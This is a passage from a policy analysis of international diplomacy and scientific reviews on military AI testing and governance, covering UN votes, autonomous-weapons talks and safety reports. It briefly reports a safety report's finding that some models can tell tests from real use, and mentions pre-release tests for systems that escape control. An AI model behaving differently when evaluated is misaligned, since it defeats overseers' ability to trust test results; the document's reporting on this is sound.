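The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly. In November 2024 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed their resolution with 165 votes, including those of the United States and China, according to Times Examiner's *UN Backs Artificial Intelligence For Army* (2024). In December 2025 the full Assembly adopted a follow-up by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. This time the United States voted against it, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

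American diplomats said that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI, according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. They objected to who might control AI rather than to testing it, which leaves room for technical work that creates no new authority. However, a government suspicious of the UN may not make that distinction.

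These resolutions require very little. The first asked the secretary-general to collect opinions on military AI, and the second arranged three days of talks about his report. Only 31 member states contributed to the report, while 73 had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists the 11 priorities that states suggested for future dialogue. None mentions testing or technical research by name. The closest is sharing good practices, which is so broad that it might not include either.

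The talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to simple exchanges of information, but reached no consensus. Many worried that AI would leave people less time to think and would multiply the harm from errors. They largely agreed that they should meet again. The mandate for the talks, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, required the office to send the First Committee a written factual summary.

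Another resolution from December 2025 bears more directly on early warning and nuclear command. It demanded that people keep control and oversight of command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France opposed it, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it, according to RSIS. China therefore either abstained or did not vote. A year earlier, Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution also covered the systems that support that decision.

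### The weapons convention

Governments have spent longest on autonomous weapons, which they discuss mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. A group of government experts has worked on the issue since 2017, and many members now want to ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest.

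The experts still disagree about how to define an autonomous weapon. Some states, including India, Japan and Singapore, would define it as one that identifies, selects and engages targets. Britain, Switzerland and most others would leave out "identify" because they think selecting a target already includes identifying it. The wording could decide whether a given missile falls under any future rules on testing.

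The idea that people should exercise "context-appropriate human control and judgment" has more support. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) think existing law implies this, while the United States considers it useful guidance but not a legal duty. Matching control to context is sensible, since a mine-hunting drone in an empty sea needs less supervision than an armed one over a city. But this kind of control is hard to test for, because engineers can measure how often a detector is wrong but need a separate trial with real operators to learn whether those operators would catch the mistakes.

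At their seventh review conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, the convention's members gave the experts two more years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. Nearly 100 states pushed for one, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those that opposed it, and the convention makes decisions by consensus, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

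The most interesting proposal for reliability comes from the ICRC, which wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. To apply such a ban, a government would have to test a weapon in conditions like those of war to learn how often it does something its users did not expect. The ban could therefore create demand for the research that the declarations only encourage. But it would also give governments a reason to avoid thorough tests, which might show that their own weapons were illegal.

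### Two reviews of the science

Researchers have agreed on much more technical detail than diplomats have. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. They came from universities, companies and government institutes, including leading American AI companies and Tsinghua University in Beijing. They published the results as the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities.

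The Singapore Consensus divides the work into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. For the first, researchers want better ways to specify what a system should do and to verify that it does it. For the second, they want precise, repeatable measurements and better conditions for independent audits. A defence ministry choosing an intelligence tool needs all of these. The participants also argued that competitors can gain by sharing some safety research, as rival aircraft makers do.

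The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews existing evidence, somewhat as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Its most relevant warning for military buyers is that tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in use, partly because some models can distinguish tests from real use.

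Both documents define their subject mainly by the type of technology, general-purpose AI, rather than by who uses it. That includes a chatbot in an intelligence office but not a small program built only to spot tanks, so the reviews are less directly useful for much of the software used in targeting.

Neither document binds a government, and official interest in the subject has been uneven. Bruun and colleagues report that the organisers of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 did not invite Bengio to present the first edition's conclusions in the official programme. The summit's declaration put more emphasis on innovation and access to AI. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not.

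### The UN scientific panel

The United Nations has its own expert group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose terms the General Assembly adopted without a vote in August 2025. The terms explicitly limit the panel to reporting on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military uses of AI. The same limit applies to a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others will discuss subjects such as safe and trustworthy AI.

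The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed them to three-year terms by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said her government would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian states might influence.

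In November 2026 Russia proposed a resolution supporting the panel and the dialogue. It also left out military use, according to the Russian technology site CNews. The Assembly's economic committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. China voted in favour, according to the Russian outlet 72news. Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat at the UN, said Western states particularly disliked the resolution's provisions on sharing technology and on preventing a few countries and companies from monopolising AI.

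This is one side's account. Many of the same Western states had voted for the panel's members in February, so they can't have objected to scientific advice in general. They may have distrusted the sponsor, Russia, because it wants the world to share civilian AI but opposes binding limits on military AI. They may also have worried that sharing would help their competitors, which is a common worry about joint safety research.

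### China's position

China supports cooperation on military AI in general terms, but has endorsed few of the detailed texts. At the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing in September 2026, its defence minister, Dong Jun, urged officers from many countries to hold security dialogues on AI and to "strengthen risk assessment, experience sharing, and the establishment of rules and governance", Business Standard reports.

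The first two items overlap with the promises other states made in A Coruña to assess risks before deployment and exchange lessons learned. China did not sign, but given this overlap, it is unlikely to object to risk assessment or shared lessons as such. Reports of Dong's speech don't specify what "experience" he meant. States can easily share their experience of writing regulations. Engineers would learn far more from a failed trial, but disclosing one would be far more embarrassing for a defence ministry.

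China seems more comfortable with the United Nations and bodies it helped design. Its 2025 action plan on AI governance relies heavily on international organisations and helping developing countries, and China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. He also said that opposition to this served some major powers' attempts to keep their technological lead through monopoly, according to CNews.

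China's record on military AI is more cautious than these speeches. It abstained on the Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, which 164 states supported, and it has insisted that the CCW talks cover only "lethal" weapons. China could make Dong's offer more concrete by publishing a test procedure that its armed forces use for a harmless piece of equipment, such as a driverless supply truck, and inviting others to criticise it.

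### Aims without research, and research without armies

To some extent, these documents show that states agree on aims for military AI without doing any research, and exclude the military from the research they do agree on. Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation within the UN between military and civilian AI, and the texts on military AI contain many good intentions but almost no experiments.

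The word "agree" is hard to apply to one entry in the table, the declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI but included no binding steps, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

| Document or vote | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Military AI* | | | |
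| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Over 50 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 47 states that November | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Over 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN military AI resolution, 2024 (committee) | 165 votes | For | For |
| UN military AI resolution, 2025 | 167 votes | Against | Did not oppose or abstain |
| UN autonomous weapons resolution, 2025 | 164 votes | Against | Abstained |
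| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 states by July | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| *Civilian AI* | | | |
| UN scientific panel's members, 2026 | 117 votes | Against | For |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Dozens of states | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have not both endorsed a REAIM text since 2023. On civilian AI, the United States opposed a panel to review the science but endorsed a nonbinding declaration. Its votes changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, including on military resolutions much like those it had supported before. The United States seems to have cared less about whether a text dealt with military AI or research than about whether it might give an international body some authority.

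The two subjects also overlap in places. The A Coruña text includes research on reliability. The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report cover models that armies buy. The European Union traditionally kept military and civilian AI apart, but Bruun and colleagues point out that its 2025 strategy for spreading the use of AI includes defence among 11 priority sectors.

The division between civilian and military AI arguably matters little, because armies use some of the same models as civilians, so civilian findings carry over. Experts from the United States and China who discussed testing reached a similar view in a white paper summarised by the think tank CNAS (2024). They wrote that civilian and military AI share features that affect how people should test them, and that both need testing from the first design until they leave service. The Political Declaration has much the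 same testing requirement for armed forces.

Much civilian safety testing, however, has a purpose other than making models reliable. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that American, Chinese, European and other frameworks are converging on pre-release tests for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. The first three arise mostly when a model does what a malicious user wants, so a model could pass the tests for them and still make mistakes in routine work such as reading a cargo manifest.

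The proposed rules would also apply only to the largest models, those trained with around 10²⁶ calculations or more. A detector small enough to run on a drone would normally take far fewer to train, so the rules would not require it to be tested, even though it might help choose a target.

Even a civilian test of ordinary errors covers only part of the job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot misreads 1 percent of the documents in a civilian test. Nine-tenths of an intelligence office's documents resemble those in the test, and the rest are intercepted messages full of slang and code words, of which it misreads 20 percent. Its overall error rate is

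0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

That is nearly three times the rate in the civilian test, and about 69 percent of the errors come from the intercepted messages. The civilian result is still useful, because the office can concentrate its own testing on those messages. But it would be a mistake to assume that the civilian test's 1 percent error rate applies to the office's own use.

The UN panel can review published research on why models fail, but it has no mandate to examine failures in intelligence offices or on battlefields. A separate group could examine these failures, and the governments that signed the A Coruña text would be natural sponsors. They include every country in the international network of AI safety institutes except the United States. They have already endorsed research on military reliability, and their institutes have learned to test models together. They could begin by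 asking the institutes to build a robustness test for one military task, using synthetic data.
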